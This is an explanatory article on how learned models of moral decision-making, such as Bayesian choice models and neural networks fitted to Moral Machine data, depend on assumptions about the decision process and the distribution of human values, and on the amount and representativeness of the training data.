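# How learned models of moral decisions depend on their training data when the distribution of human values is unknown

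## How a model learns moral decisions from human choices

A learned moral decision model is a statistical model that researchers fit to human moral choices or judgments and use to predict or make such decisions. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) lists examples from self-driving cars, kidney allocation, food donation and the use of antimicrobial drugs. The alternative is to write the moral rules by hand, but ethicists disagree over which rules to use. *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments* (Sivill, 2019) describes how this disagreement has pushed researchers toward systems that learn from examples. Those examples come from particular people answering particular questions. Nobody knows how moral values vary across a population or how a person turns values into a choice, so anyone who builds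 such a model has to assume these things or estimate them from the data.

Many of these models use an account of moral judgment that Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017) developed in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*. They wanted to explain how children learn right and wrong when they rarely hear principles stated and mostly watch adults decide. The account treats a moral theory as a weighted set of principles for valuing other people. A child learns the theory by inferring the weights from a few noisy examples of behaviour, and a computer can attempt the same inference.

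### From a dilemma to a probability

The researcher first turns each case into numbers. In *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) describe each outcome of a car crash by counting who survives it and in what circumstances, and then convert the counts into 18 more general features. For instance, a female doctor adds one to "female" and one to "doctor". They pair these features with the person's choice, coded 1 for making the car swerve and 0 for letting it stay on course. Some other systems learn instead from written descriptions and people's verdicts on them.

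What the researcher fits is a set of moral weights, written w, which express how much a person counts each feature. The utility of an option is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight:

u = w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …

This utility can include non-utilitarian considerations. In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) added penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally to the same sum as the values of the characters, so a reluctance to intervene becomes another weight in the model.

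People hesitate and slip, so they do not always choose the option with the higher utility. The logistic choice rule, which researchers in preference learning call the Bradley-Terry model, turns the difference between two utilities into a probability:

P(choose A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u_A − u_B)))

Equal utilities give 50%, and the probability climbs toward 100% as A pulls ahead. Take a car that can spare either two children who are crossing on red or three adults who are crossing on green, and a person with these invented weights:

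| Feature | Weight | A: spare the children | B: spare the adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| People spared | 0.4 | 2 | 3 |
| Children among them | 1.0 | 2 | 0 |
| People crossing legally | 0.3 | 0 | 3 |
| Utility | | 2.8 | 2.1 |

The difference is 0.7, and 1/(1 + exp(−0.7)) is about 0.67, so this person has a 67% chance of sparing the children. If the weight on children drops to 0.5, the utility of A falls to 1.8 and the probability to 43%. If all three weights double, their ratios stay the same but the 67% becomes 80%, so the overall size of the weights reflects how consistently a person chooses as well as what they care about. Even a model with exactly the right weights for this person would be wrong about a third of the time if the person faced this dilemma repeatedly.

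To fit the model, the researcher reverses the calculation, starting with the known choices and looking for the weights. Suppose the person spared the children. That choice had a probability of 0.67 with a weight of 1.0 on children and 0.43 with a weight of 0.5, so it is about 1.6 times as likely under the higher weight. For each set of weights, the researcher multiplies the probabilities of all the recorded choices, then keeps the weights that give the largest product. Bayesian versions combine the product with a prior belief about which weights are plausible.

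Fitting the model produces a list of weights. The choice rule uses them to calculate a probability for any pair of options that the same features can describe, including pairs nobody has answered. Researchers check these predictions against answers they left out of the fitting. Kim and colleagues fitted their model to each respondent's first eight answers and predicted the other five. Sivill rebuilt the model on data from a German experiment in which people steered a virtual car between lanes with different victims, and reports a predictive accuracy of 82%.

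### The Moral Machine survey

Kim and colleagues took their answers from the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and elsewhere opened in June 2016. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) report 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries, dependencies and territories, made in ten languages by more than 2.3 million people. Visitors see a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. One group dies if the car stays on course, and another dies if it swerves. Visitors answer the question "What should the self-driving car do?" by clicking on one of the two outcomes. This is a forced choice, because they cannot abstain, call a tie or ask for equal treatment.

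The 20 character types include ordinary men, women, boys and girls, as well as elderly people, a baby in a stroller, a pregnant woman, doctors, executives, athletes, large people, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. Each side of a dilemma normally has one to five characters. Visitors answer 13 dilemmas per session. One is entirely random, and the other 12 include two for each of six contrasts: humans against pets, more lives against fewer, young against old, male against female, fit against large, and higher against lower social status. The software also randomly varies which group dies if the car does nothing, whether a group is inside the car or on the road, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. In every outcome, it is certain who will die, which Awad and colleagues admit is technologically unrealistic.

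For each of nine factors, the researchers computed an average marginal component effect rather than fitting moral weights themselves. This effect is the change in the probability that a group survives when one attribute changes, averaged over the other attributes. Young groups were 49 percentage points more likely to survive than elderly ones, while the preference for staying on course over swerving was only 6 points. Because the data are public, many others have since fitted models to them. *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) describes a newer use, in which researchers compare the answers of large language models (the systems behind chatbots) with those of the human respondents.

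### Size and representativeness

Even a dataset of forty million answers can be unrepresentative of the population the model will serve, because a larger sample reduces only random error. For the answers to resemble those of that population, the sample must be representative, meaning that the relevant characteristics occur in the same proportions in both.

Suppose a population has two equal groups, and 80% of one group and 40% of the other would spare the children. The true figure for the whole population is then 60%. If a survey draws nine tenths of its answers from the group that favours the children, its estimate will be about 76%. The standard error of that estimate is about 1.4 percentage points with a thousand answers and less than a hundredth of a point with forty million, but the bias is 16 points in both cases. A random sample of a thousand people would therefore give a more accurate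 estimate than the biased survey of forty million.

The standard error on the Moral Machine's age effect is similarly small, at 0.08 of a percentage point, but it measures uncertainty about the effect among the kind of people who visited the site. Awad and colleagues call their sample self-selected and warn policymakers not to treat it as definitive evidence of what societies prefer. They also point out that recruiting representative samples in hundreds of countries would be close to impossible, and that their country results agree with cultural groupings established by other researchers. That agreement is better evidence for the broad differences between countries than for the accuracy of any single percentage in a given country.

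The dataset is large but covers the possible dilemmas unevenly. In their supplement, Awad and colleagues count about 26 million distinct designed dilemmas. About 21 million of these set more lives against fewer and only 14,238 set men against women, yet every session includes two questions of each type. If all sessions were complete and dilemmas of each type were drawn evenly, each gender dilemma would have received over 400 answers, while the dilemmas about numbers would have received fewer than one answer for every three dilemmas. A model has to predict the missing answers from its assumptions about how features combine.

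### Predicting a choice and justifying a decision

High accuracy on held-out answers is evidence that a model matches what people like the respondents would choose. The test cannot show whether a car ought to make the same choices, because the held-out answers come from the same people as the training answers.

In 2017, a German ethics commission on automated driving proposed to prohibit any distinction between potential victims by personal features such as age. Yet sparing the young was one of the strongest preferences in the survey by Awad and colleagues. A car that followed the German rule would therefore predict the respondents' choices poorly, but accuracy alone cannot settle whether the rule or the preferences need correcting. Awad and colleagues write that public preferences should not necessarily be the main arbiter of policy, and that they do not endorse valuing some humans above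 others.

Other work moves more readily from predicting people's choices to making decisions. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) uses 18,254,285 Moral Machine comparisons from 1,303,778 people, treats those people as voters, and computes which option would win. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) measures a language model's "alignment" as its distance from the average human respondent on the nine factors, so a model would have to share the respondents' preference for the young to score perfectly. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) objects that this kind of work treats survey data as a proxy for moral facts, although Awad has described the experiment's original purpose as purely descriptive. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) makes a similar complaint about Kim and colleagues' model, that designers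 who copy a region's values into a vehicle also copy its biases.

There is still a decent argument for giving people's choices some authority. People affected by a system have a claim to a say in how it behaves, and as Awad and colleagues note, drivers will not buy cars whose ethics they find repugnant. But that claim is a moral premise, and no amount of data from crash dilemmas could establish it. Someone who accepts it has good reason to want an accurate model of people's choices, while someone who agrees with the German commission about age will regard a more accurate model as only a better description of a mistake.

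### The two unknowns

Fitting weights, even just to predict choices, requires a decision process and a value distribution, neither of which anyone has observed directly. The decision process is the rule, including error and habit, by which a person's values produce a choice. The value distribution is the way moral weights vary across a population, including their averages, spread, skew and subgroups. Wiedeman, Wang and Kruger (2020) write in *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning* that a neural network, a flexible model with no built-in theory of choice, would not have to assume either in advance.

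Kim and colleagues assume that everybody decides by adding up weighted features, but many people apparently don't. When Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 Americans about who should receive a kidney, ten of them used thresholds or other non-linear readings of a feature. Some, for example, considered whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. Other participants counted how many features favoured each patient. In the crash dilemma above, one feature favours A (more children) and two favour B (more people, and more people crossing legally), so someone who counted features would spare the adults every time, whereas the weighted sum gave the children a 67% chance. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, accommodate such habits with a two-step model, in which a person first edits each feature and then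 compares the edited options. Under stricter assumptions, their model reduces to the ordinary logistic one.

Some evidence supports the simple rule. Among 1,727 American respondents, Kim and colleagues found that answers took longer when their model put the probability near one half, as expected if people were weighing two nearly equal sums. A nearly even tally would presumably also take longer, so the finding does not favor the logistic rule over a tally. Some recorded choices are also hard to interpret as anyone's values. Agrawal and colleagues found a dilemma in which over 99% of 649 participants had the car kill four people to save a dog and three cats. The researchers suspect noise, since their choice model and their neural network both predicted the opposite.

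The value distribution matters because two populations with the same average weights can reach opposite majority decisions. Suppose the other weights from the crash dilemma stay fixed and only the weight on children varies. If everyone gives children a weight of 0.75, about 55% will spare them. If four fifths of the population give children a weight of 0.25 and the remaining fifth give them 2.75, the average is still 0.75, but only about 45% will spare them.

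Researchers have divided the population in different ways. Agrawal and colleagues fitted a single set of weights to about 15 million decisions, which ignores differences between people. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) fits one set for each of 137 countries. Kim and colleagues wanted one set for each respondent, but a full session yields only 13 two-way answers, too few to determine their model's 18 weights. They therefore used a hierarchical Bayesian model, which estimates each person's weights together with the distribution of weights across the group. This method requires assuming a shape for that distribution.

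## Assuming the distribution of values or learning it

Kim and colleagues assumed that people's moral weights follow a normal distribution, so most people are close to the average, and people far above it are as rare as people far below it. Wiedeman and colleagues trained a neural network without this assumption and compared it with the Bayesian model on simulated populations. The network predicted better when the population's values were skewed, and the researchers take this as a reason for confidence in networks for moral decisions. To judge that conclusion, we need to look more closely at what the Bayesian model does with a handful of answers.

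### From characters to features

Kim and colleagues compute their 18 features from 24 counts, which cover the twenty characters and circumstances such as crossing on red. They multiply the counts by a table of zeros and ones with a row for each feature and a column for each count. A one means that the character in that column has the feature in that row.

The table reduces the number of weights to estimate from the answers from 24 to 18, and a choice about old men also counts as evidence about old women. But the 18 weights cannot express some values, such as those of someone who gives female doctors extra weight beyond what they give to women and to doctors separately.

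Choosing the features is harder outside the crash dilemma. Sivill applied the same method to 20 more varied dilemmas, from coma patients to bear attacks, using answers from 224 people. Accuracy rose as Sivill added hand-designed features but fell after the seventh, and with eleven the fitting procedure no longer converged. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) had a language model choose the features. The model wrote reasons for picking either side of many moral dilemmas and condensed them into ten dimensions, such as how private or public an action is. The original text representation has 4,096 numbers per option. In an experiment with 450 people, a model restricted to the ten dimensions predicted held-out choices better than one restricted to random directions. When each person gives few answers, a good guess about what matters to people can make up for some of the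 missing data.

### Individuals and their group

Each respondent i has their own set of weights, and the model treats these sets as draws from a single normal distribution:

w_i ~ Normal(w^g, Σ^g)

Here w^g holds the group's average weight on each feature, which Kim and colleagues call the group norm. The covariance matrix Σ^g describes how the members differ. Its diagonal gives the variance of each weight, so a large entry for "young" would mean members disagree a lot about how much weight to give youth. The other entries show whether people who weigh one feature heavily also tend to weigh another heavily.

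Kim and colleagues give infancy and pregnancy as an example of two weights that are probably correlated. Suppose the correlation in some group is 0.8 and the two weights have equal variance. If a respondent's answers indicate an infancy weight one unit above the group average, the model will estimate their pregnancy weight at about 0.8 units above average, even if they never saw a dilemma with a pregnant woman.

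The group norm and the covariance matrix are unknown too, so they need prior beliefs, or priors, of their own. Kim and colleagues centred the group norm on zero. For the correlations they used a standard prior called LKJ, at a setting that mildly favours weak correlations. Bayes' rule combines everything:

P(w, w^g, Σ^g | answers) ∝ P(answers | w) × P(w | w^g, Σ^g) × P(w^g) × P(Σ^g)

P(answers | w) is the product of the logistic probabilities of all recorded choices. P(w | w^g, Σ^g) is high when the individual weights fit the group's distribution, and the remaining factors are the priors. The computer estimates all unknowns together, so one person's answers shift the estimate of the group, which shifts the estimates for everyone else.

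Kim and colleagues fitted the model to 1,287 two-way answers from 99 people from Denmark. The model has 18 weights for each person, 1,782 in all, plus 18 averages, 18 variances and 153 correlations for the group. There are more unknowns (1,971) than answers, so the model can produce sensible estimates only because the assumed distribution ties the individual weights to one another.

### Why pooling helps

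Suppose a model has a single weight, on sparing a child, and someone answers eight questions in which the options differ only by one child. If they spare the child all eight times, maximum likelihood, which picks the weight that makes the recorded answers most probable, has no finite solution, because a larger weight always makes those answers more probable. As the weight grows, the predicted probability that the person will spare the child on a ninth such question approaches 1.

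Now suppose we estimate from other people's answers that weights on children average 1.0 in this group, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The most plausible weight for this person is then about 1.4, which gives an 80% chance of sparing the child next time. Someone who split their eight answers evenly would have an estimated weight of 0 from their own answers alone and about 0.67 with the group taken into account.

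The group's values influence a person's estimate less as that person gives more answers. After 80 evenly split answers, the estimate would drop to about 0.17. With only eight, the estimate for a person who is indifferent to age still includes much of the group's preference for children. Pooling lowers the average error across people but raises the error for those with unusual values.

Kim and colleagues tested their model on 10,000 randomly selected visitors who had completed at least one session of the Moral Machine. They sampled 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 people at a time and treated each sample as one group. With eight answers per person, the training data ranged from 32 to 1,024 answers.

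They compared the hierarchical model with three simpler ones. Two of these gave everybody the same weights, one on the original characters and circumstances and the other on the 18 features. Both improved as the number of respondents grew, and the one using features predicted better. The third model gave each respondent separate weights but had no group distribution. Its accuracy stayed flat because, in that model, a new respondent adds no information about anyone else. The hierarchical model kept improving with more respondents and ended up more accurate than all three.

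Kim and colleagues attribute the gap between the hierarchical model and the model with separate weights to the group structure. But the model with separate weights also lacked the correlations between features, so the gap measures the combined effect of both. The order of the answers may also have mattered. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) warns that a person's first few choices can be unstable and may not reflect their later preferences. Kim and colleagues fitted their model to those early choices, which probably hurt the model with separate weights more than the models that could also use other people's choices.

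### Where a normal model goes wrong

None of these comparisons tested the assumption of a normal distribution, since every model in them used normal priors. The shape of the distribution can matter. Suppose 80% of people have a weight of +0.5 on some feature and 20% have a weight of −2. The average is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 2 = 0, and the variance is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 4 = 1. A normal distribution with the same average and variance puts half the population above zero and half below, so it predicts an even split between option A, which has more of the feature, and option B, which has less.

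| How people choose | True share choosing A | Normal model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic choice rule, A has 1 unit more | 52% | 50% |
| Logistic choice rule, A has 5 units more | 74% | 50% |
| Everyone always follows their weights | 80% | 50% |

In the close case, randomness in people's choices almost hides the mistake. The majority's mild preference has little effect on their choices, while the minority's strong preference has a clear effect on theirs, so the two nearly cancel. The error grows to 24 percentage points when the options differ by five units. A normal model could therefore fit a survey of close dilemmas quite well and still predict choices in lopsided ones badly.

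Predictions about individuals are less affected, because each person's own answers can correct the prior. Suppose someone in the majority always follows their weights and picks A in eight one-unit questions. Starting from the normal distribution, the model would estimate this person's weight at about 1.5. This estimate is three times too high, but it has the right sign and predicts A. The wrong shape matters most when the model has few or no answers from a person.

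### The simulated populations

Nobody can look up the true weights of real respondents, so Wiedeman and colleagues invented respondents whose weights they knew. They started from a normal population with averages and covariances based roughly on the Danish estimates of Kim and colleagues. From it they made five skewed populations by transforming each weight separately:

new weight = ξ + (α/κ) × (1 − exp(−κz))

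In this formula, z is the number of standard deviations between the original weight and its average. The shape parameter κ controls the skew, and the researchers chose ξ and α to keep each weight's average and variance the same. The average magnitude of κ in the five populations was roughly 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5, and its sign varied from feature to feature.

These numbers may look modest, but the formula implies drastic changes:

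| Size of κ | Width of the range that holds the middle half of people, in standard deviations | Share of people on the more common side of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (normal) | 1.35 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1.14 | 60% |
| 1 | 0.67 | 69% |
| 1.5 | 0.27 | 77% |
| 2 | 0.07 | 84% |
| 2.5 | 0.01 | 89% |

At a κ of 2, nearly everyone has almost the same weight, and a few extreme people account for most of the variance. Some individual weights had a κ much larger in magnitude, such as the weight on youth in the most skewed population, where κ was −4.59.

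Each simulated participant answered 13 randomly generated dilemmas with up to five characters on each side. Three quarters of the dilemmas had the same number of characters on both sides, so that choices would not depend only on the number of lives. The participants chose by the logistic choice rule of Kim and colleagues. In a separate run, they always chose the option with the higher utility. Each population had 3,000 participants, and the researchers set aside 1,000 of them for testing.

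The hierarchical Bayesian model used the true group average and covariance, assumed the weights were normally distributed across the group, and estimated each test participant's weights from eight answers. The maximum-likelihood model used the same eight answers but no information about the group. The neural network predicted a choice directly from the description of a dilemma, without estimating weights. It was trained on eight answers from each of 25, 50, 200, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 other participants, with five more from each for validation. As an upper limit, the researchers also computed how well a model would predict choices given every participant's exact weights.

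The network generally improved with more training participants, although 1,000 sometimes gave slightly worse results than a smaller sample. It beat the Bayesian model on skewed populations when trained on 2,000 participants. The Bayesian model beat maximum likelihood in every population, including those where its assumption was badly wrong, and the accuracy of maximum likelihood hardly depended on the population. The researchers tried fine-tuning the network on eight answers from the person whose choices it would predict. This made no significant difference, so they dropped it, and the final network gave the same prediction for everyone who faced the same dilemma. The differences between populations generally grew when participants always followed their weights. An abstract dilemma with 16 unnamed features produced the same overall pattern.

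### What the network's win is evidence for

The network did better on skewed populations than on the normal one, which slightly surprised Wiedeman and colleagues. They suggest that skewed populations are easier to predict because, for a given variance, the normal distribution is the most unpredictable. The widths in the table support that explanation. If almost everybody has the same weights, one prediction for everybody will nearly always match the choice each person's weights favour, so eight personal answers can add very little. The Bayesian model's accuracy also rose with skew once the average κ passed 0.5, presumably for the same reason.

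The network could therefore succeed without recovering the value distribution. It learns the share of people who choose each option in a given dilemma. In the population of +0.5s and −2s, it would learn that 52% choose A in the close case and 74% in the lopsided one. Those shares are useful for predicting the majority, but the network's output would not show that one person in five strongly disagrees.

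Wiedeman and colleagues say the network has a distinct advantage because it assumes neither a value distribution nor a decision process. Their experiment tested only the first half of this claim. It varied the distribution, but all simulated participants decided by adding up weighted features, with or without random error. A network may well be able to learn the tallies and thresholds that Keswani and colleagues heard about in their interviews, but no simulated participant used them.

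Wiedeman and colleagues describe giving the Bayesian model the true average and covariance as a best case for it, which seems fair for a mildly skewed population. With a κ of 2, however, nearly three quarters of a weight's variance comes from roughly the most extreme person in 3,000. A normal prior with that variance is far too wide for everybody else, so the model overreacts to eight noisy answers. The original method of Kim and colleagues estimates the spread from the answers, so in these populations it would probably have found a much narrower distribution and made better predictions, even though it would still have assumed the wrong shape.

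The transformation also changes the correlations between weights. Wiedeman and colleagues write that it preserves the covariance, but the formula preserves only the average and variance of each weight. If two weights have a correlation of 0.8 in the normal population and both receive a κ of 2, their correlation falls to about 0.44. If one receives 2 and the other −2, it falls to about 0.02. The covariance given to the Bayesian model was therefore partly wrong for the skewed populations, so the network's lead reflects more than the difference between a normal and a skewed shape.

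Despite these handicaps, the Bayesian model beat the model with no group information every time. Even a poor description of the group apparently helps when each person gives eight answers.

The simulation does not test the effect of biased samples, because the researchers drew the training and test participants at random from the same population, which made the training sample representative. Dropping the assumption of a normal distribution would not correct for self-selection in a real survey. If anything, a network without answers from the person it is predicting is more vulnerable to self-selection, because it cannot detect that this person differs from the people in its training data.

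Other neural models do use personal answers. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of learned voting and alignment methods, describes PAL, a 2024 framework that learns a common space of preferences from many people and then adapts to a new user from a few examples. PAL also pools information across people, but it uses a learned space instead of a covariance matrix. The failure of fine-tuning in the simulation therefore seems to reflect a weakness of one network and one procedure, tested on populations where personal answers often added little information.

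### Looser priors

Researchers who doubt that values are normally distributed can also keep the Bayesian method and change its priors. Sivill did this with the German driving data, which came from 201 participants who each completed 24 test scenarios. Sivill suspected that Kim and colleagues had chosen their priors for convenience and asked whether people's values cluster so tightly around a group norm.

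Sivill changed the assumptions in several ways:

- Sivill moved the LKJ setting for correlations from 2 to 1, which makes strong correlations as plausible as weak ones. Accuracy was highest at 1.
- For the standard deviations, Sivill replaced a narrow normal prior with a half-Cauchy distribution of scale 10. This is a very loose prior, with half its probability on standard deviations above 10. It improved accuracy by a statistically significant amount.
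- For the weights themselves, Sivill tried a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom. It looks like a bell curve with heavier tails: about 3% of people lie more than three scale units from the centre, against 0.3% under a normal distribution.

Combining the changes gave the highest accuracy on one train-test split, but the half-Cauchy version was the most stable across splits.

Sivill then made a different change, which raised accuracy further, from 82% to 85.5%. After driving, participants had rated general statements from one to seven, for example on whether protecting oneself should take priority over protecting others. Sivill centred each person's prior halfway between the group norm and that person's own ratings, and interprets the gain as evidence that people's general principles shape how they weigh particular cases. But the ratings are extra information about each person,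 so the gain is weak evidence about which distribution fits the population. The results also varied widely depending on how the data were divided.

These experiments show that the priors affect predictions when data are limited. They do not answer the challenge from Wiedeman and colleagues, because a Student-t distribution is symmetrical, like a normal one. It allows for more extremists on both sides, whereas a skewed population has them mostly on one side.

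### Skewed and mixed populations

Bayesian models can also handle skew and subgroups. If a Bayesian model's prior is the distribution the participants were drawn from, no other method using the same information can predict better on average. Wiedeman and colleagues created that distribution but did not give it to a Bayesian model, so their comparison cannot separate the benefit of using a network from the benefit of no longer assuming that values are normally distributed.

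Outside a simulation, nobody knows the right distribution, so a model has to learn it with a flexible prior. Economists have worked on this problem for decades using mixed logit, which combines the logistic choice rule with weights that vary across people. The hierarchical model of Kim and colleagues is a mixed logit with normally distributed weights. *MixDPO* (2026), which adapts mixed logit to the tuning of language models, notes that researchers have long used mixtures to represent distinct segments of a population. A mixture describes the population as several groups, each with its own average and share of the population. Two groups would be enough for the example of +0.5s and −2s.

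Some versions assume even less about the distribution. *Random taste heterogeneity in discrete choice models* (2018) represents the population as a grid of points, each a set of weights, and estimates the location of each point and the share of people who belong to it. *A Dirichlet Process Mixture Model of Discrete Choice* (2018) also infers the number of groups from the data. In a study of motorists' route choices, its model predicted held-out choices better than mixed logit models with the usual distributions, and better than a model that required researchers to fix the number of groups in advance. That is only one dataset, and route choice may be a poor guide to moral choice, but the result shows that a researcher can learn the shape of a distribution while still representing values as weights.

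Learning the shape of the distribution requires more than one answer from the same person. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) prove in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* that one comparison per person can reveal the average weights but not their spread, while two per person are in principle enough to identify the whole distribution. Their proof assumes that researchers can recruit as many people as they need and ask them to make any comparison. *MoPLEx* (2026) likewise finds that isolated pairwise comparisons cannot separate the groups in a mixture.

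Keeping the normal distribution can also be reasonable. McCulloch and Neuhaus (2011), in *Misspecifying the Shape of a Random Effects Distribution*, reviewed statistical models with quantities that vary from person to person and concluded that assuming the wrong shape for their distribution often does little harm. They also simulated 200 clusters of binary outcomes, like 200 people each answering between 2 and 40 questions, with a strongly skewed true distribution. With fewer than about ten observations per cluster, the normal model, though wrong, estimated the individual quantities better than a flexible model that learned the shape. Its mean squared error was only about 5% higher than that of a model given the correct shape when each cluster had two observations, and 20% higher when each had many.

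A Moral Machine session has 13 answers, so by this standard a flexible shape would just begin to help. The comparison is loose, because the simulation had one varying quantity rather than 18, and a survey with hundreds of thousands of respondents has far more information about shape than 200 clusters do. McCulloch and Neuhaus also report exceptions. The normal assumption does noticeably worse when the population consists of two distinct points, as in the example above. It can also bias the estimated average outcome, which in a moral survey would be the share of people choosing an option. They describe models in which the effect of a feature varies across people as understudied, and say the estimated average effect may be biased. Every weight in Kim and colleagues' model varies in this way.

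McCulloch and Neuhaus warn against checking the assumption by plotting everyone's estimated weights and looking for a bell curve, because the estimates tend to take the shape assumed in the model. When they fitted the blood pressure records of 1,378 women with four different distributions, the estimated trend over time barely changed, but the histogram of individual estimates changed shape with the assumption. Held-out answers to lopsided dilemmas would be a better check, because a normal model of a divided population gets the shares most clearly wrong on those dilemmas.

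## How much data a flexible model needs

Replacing an assumption with an estimate costs data. Statisticians describe this trade by splitting a model's prediction error into bias, variance and noise. Imagine fitting the same model many times, each time to a new sample of the same size. Bias is the gap between the model's average prediction and the truth. It comes from the model's assumptions, so it remains however many answers the researcher collects. Variance measures how much the predictions scatter from one sample to the next, and it shrinks as the samples grow. Noise is the part of people's choices that no model with the same inputs could predict. For squared error, the three add up:

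expected error = bias² + variance + noise

When a share p of people choose one option, the noise is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 in a dilemma that splits people evenly and 0.09 in one where 90% agree.

In ordinary linear regression, the variance is roughly the noise times the number of weights, divided by the number of answers. Take a simple model with 22 weights whose assumptions put its predictions off by 8 percentage points, and a flexible model with 3,000 weights and no bias. If the noise is 0.2, their errors on top of the noise are:

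| Answers | Simple model (bias² + variance) | Flexible model (variance only) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0068 | 0.0600 |
| 100,000 | 0.0064 | 0.0060 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0064 | 0.0006 |

After 10,000 answers, the simple model is almost as good as it will ever be. The flexible model overtakes it at about 93,000. Even with a million answers, the flexible model lowers the total error by less than 3%, because most of the error is noise. Neural networks do not follow the regression rule exactly, but experiments with real moral choices have produced similar curves.

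### Learning curves from the Moral Machine

A learning curve shows how a model's accuracy changes with the amount of training data. Agrawal and colleagues drew such curves from 15,226,477 Moral Machine decisions in which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians. They took five random samples at each of many sizes, fitted every model to about 80% of each sample and tested it on the rest. They split each sample by dilemma, so the models were tested on dilemmas that were not in the training data.

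The "hybrid" model is the sum described earlier, with 22 weights for the characters and the two penalties. The "utilitarian" model keeps only the characters, and the "deontological" model keeps only the penalties. The neural network receives the same information as the hybrid, encoded as 42 numbers, and has over 3,000 adjustable parameters. Unlike the hybrid, it doesn't assume that a girl on the left is worth as much as a girl on the right, so it needs some of its data to learn this.

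The choice models did well on small samples but barely improved with more data, while the network started badly and kept improving until it passed them. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019), a conference version of this work, used a subset of 12,478,340 decisions. It found that the network was ahead once it had more than 100,000 decisions, or about 7,700 complete sessions of 13 answers. Kim and colleagues trained their models on at most 1,024 answers, and a network of this kind would have been unlikely to beat the choice models with so few.

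How much data a flexible model needs to outperform a simpler one depends on how wrong the simpler model is. In the simulation by Wiedeman and colleagues, 16,000 training answers were enough for the network to outperform the simpler model, but that model assumed the wrong distribution of values.

With the full dataset, the accuracies were:

| Model | Share of choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
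| Deontological | 63.0% |
| Utilitarian | 71.9% |
| Hybrid | 75.6% |
| Hybrid with features found through the network | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |
| Lookup table of majority choices | 80.4% |

On average, the network correctly predicts only 12 more decisions per thousand than the original hybrid. The differences are larger in particular dilemmas, including some where the hybrid wrongly predicted which choice the majority would make.

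### The limit set by disagreement

If 70% of people would spare the children in some dilemma, a model without information about who is answering can do no better than predict that everyone will spare them, which is wrong 30% of the time. Agrawal and colleagues estimated the resulting limit on accuracy at 80.4%, using a lookup table that predicts the majority's choice in each dilemma.

The 80.4% figure was calculated from the same answers that the table was predicting, whereas the other models were tested on new dilemmas. This makes the table look better than it is. A dilemma with only one answer counts as perfectly predictable. If people are evenly split and three of them answer, the larger side will contain 75% of the answers on average, although nobody could predict new answers with more than 50% accuracy. With 100 answers, the average is still about 54%. The real limit is therefore probably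 lower, and the network is closer to it than the table suggests.

This limit applies only to models that make the same prediction for everybody. A 70–30 split could mean that each person has a 70% chance of sparing the children, or that 70% of people always would and 30% never would. In the second case, a model with enough answers from each person could predict nearly every choice. So some of what counts as noise in a pooled model is real disagreement about values.

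Personal models have limited accuracy too, because people are not fully consistent. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 people to choose between hypothetical kidney patients in three to five sessions of 60 comparisons. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session. On average, people departed from their own usual answer to these six between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the comparison, so a model that always predicted each person's usual answer would be right only 80% to 94% of the time. People were least consistent when many features favored different patients.

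### How the network revealed missing features

In a large dataset, trying to improve a simple model by studying the dilemmas where its predictions are furthest from the recorded choices can mislead. Agrawal and colleagues show that the expected squared gap between a model and the data equals the model's squared gap from the truth plus the variance of the noise. With hundreds of thousands of dilemmas, the largest gaps are likely to be due to noise.

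The researchers therefore looked for dilemmas where the hybrid's predictions differed most from the neural network's, which draw on many similar dilemmas. This works only if the network's errors are smaller than the noise in the data. Nobody can check this directly, so they trusted the network once it predicted better than the choice model.

The network and the choice model disagreed most when people were crossing illegally and animals were crossing legally. In the conference version, Agrawal and colleagues describe a car heading for a pregnant woman who is crossing illegally, with a cat crossing legally on the other side. About 78% of respondents saved the woman. The network predicted 80% and the choice model 41%. The choice model added the penalty for swerving to the penalty for crossing illegally, and together they outweighed the difference in value between the woman and the cat. It could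 not represent a general rule that people come before animals.

The researchers added that rule as a feature, along with one for young against old and the other contrasts the Moral Machine's designers had built into the survey. These raised the accuracy from 75.6% to 76.0%. In further rounds, they added features for groups such as doctors and pregnant women, then for combinations of conditions, until the model matched the network's accuracy of 76.8%. The network still did very slightly better on a finer measure, which rewards ranking the cases correctly by probability.

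They also gave the network the six built-in contrasts as extra inputs, which helped on small samples and made almost no difference on large ones. Whether a dilemma sets people against animals, for example, depends on all twenty character counts at once, so a network needs many examples to learn that contrast. With millions of decisions, it can learn the contrast without the extra input.

Adding features indiscriminately helped much less. The researchers also tried starting with 1,562 features, including every two-way and three-way combination of the original ones, and repeatedly removing those that had no clear effect, but accuracy never rose above 75.9%.

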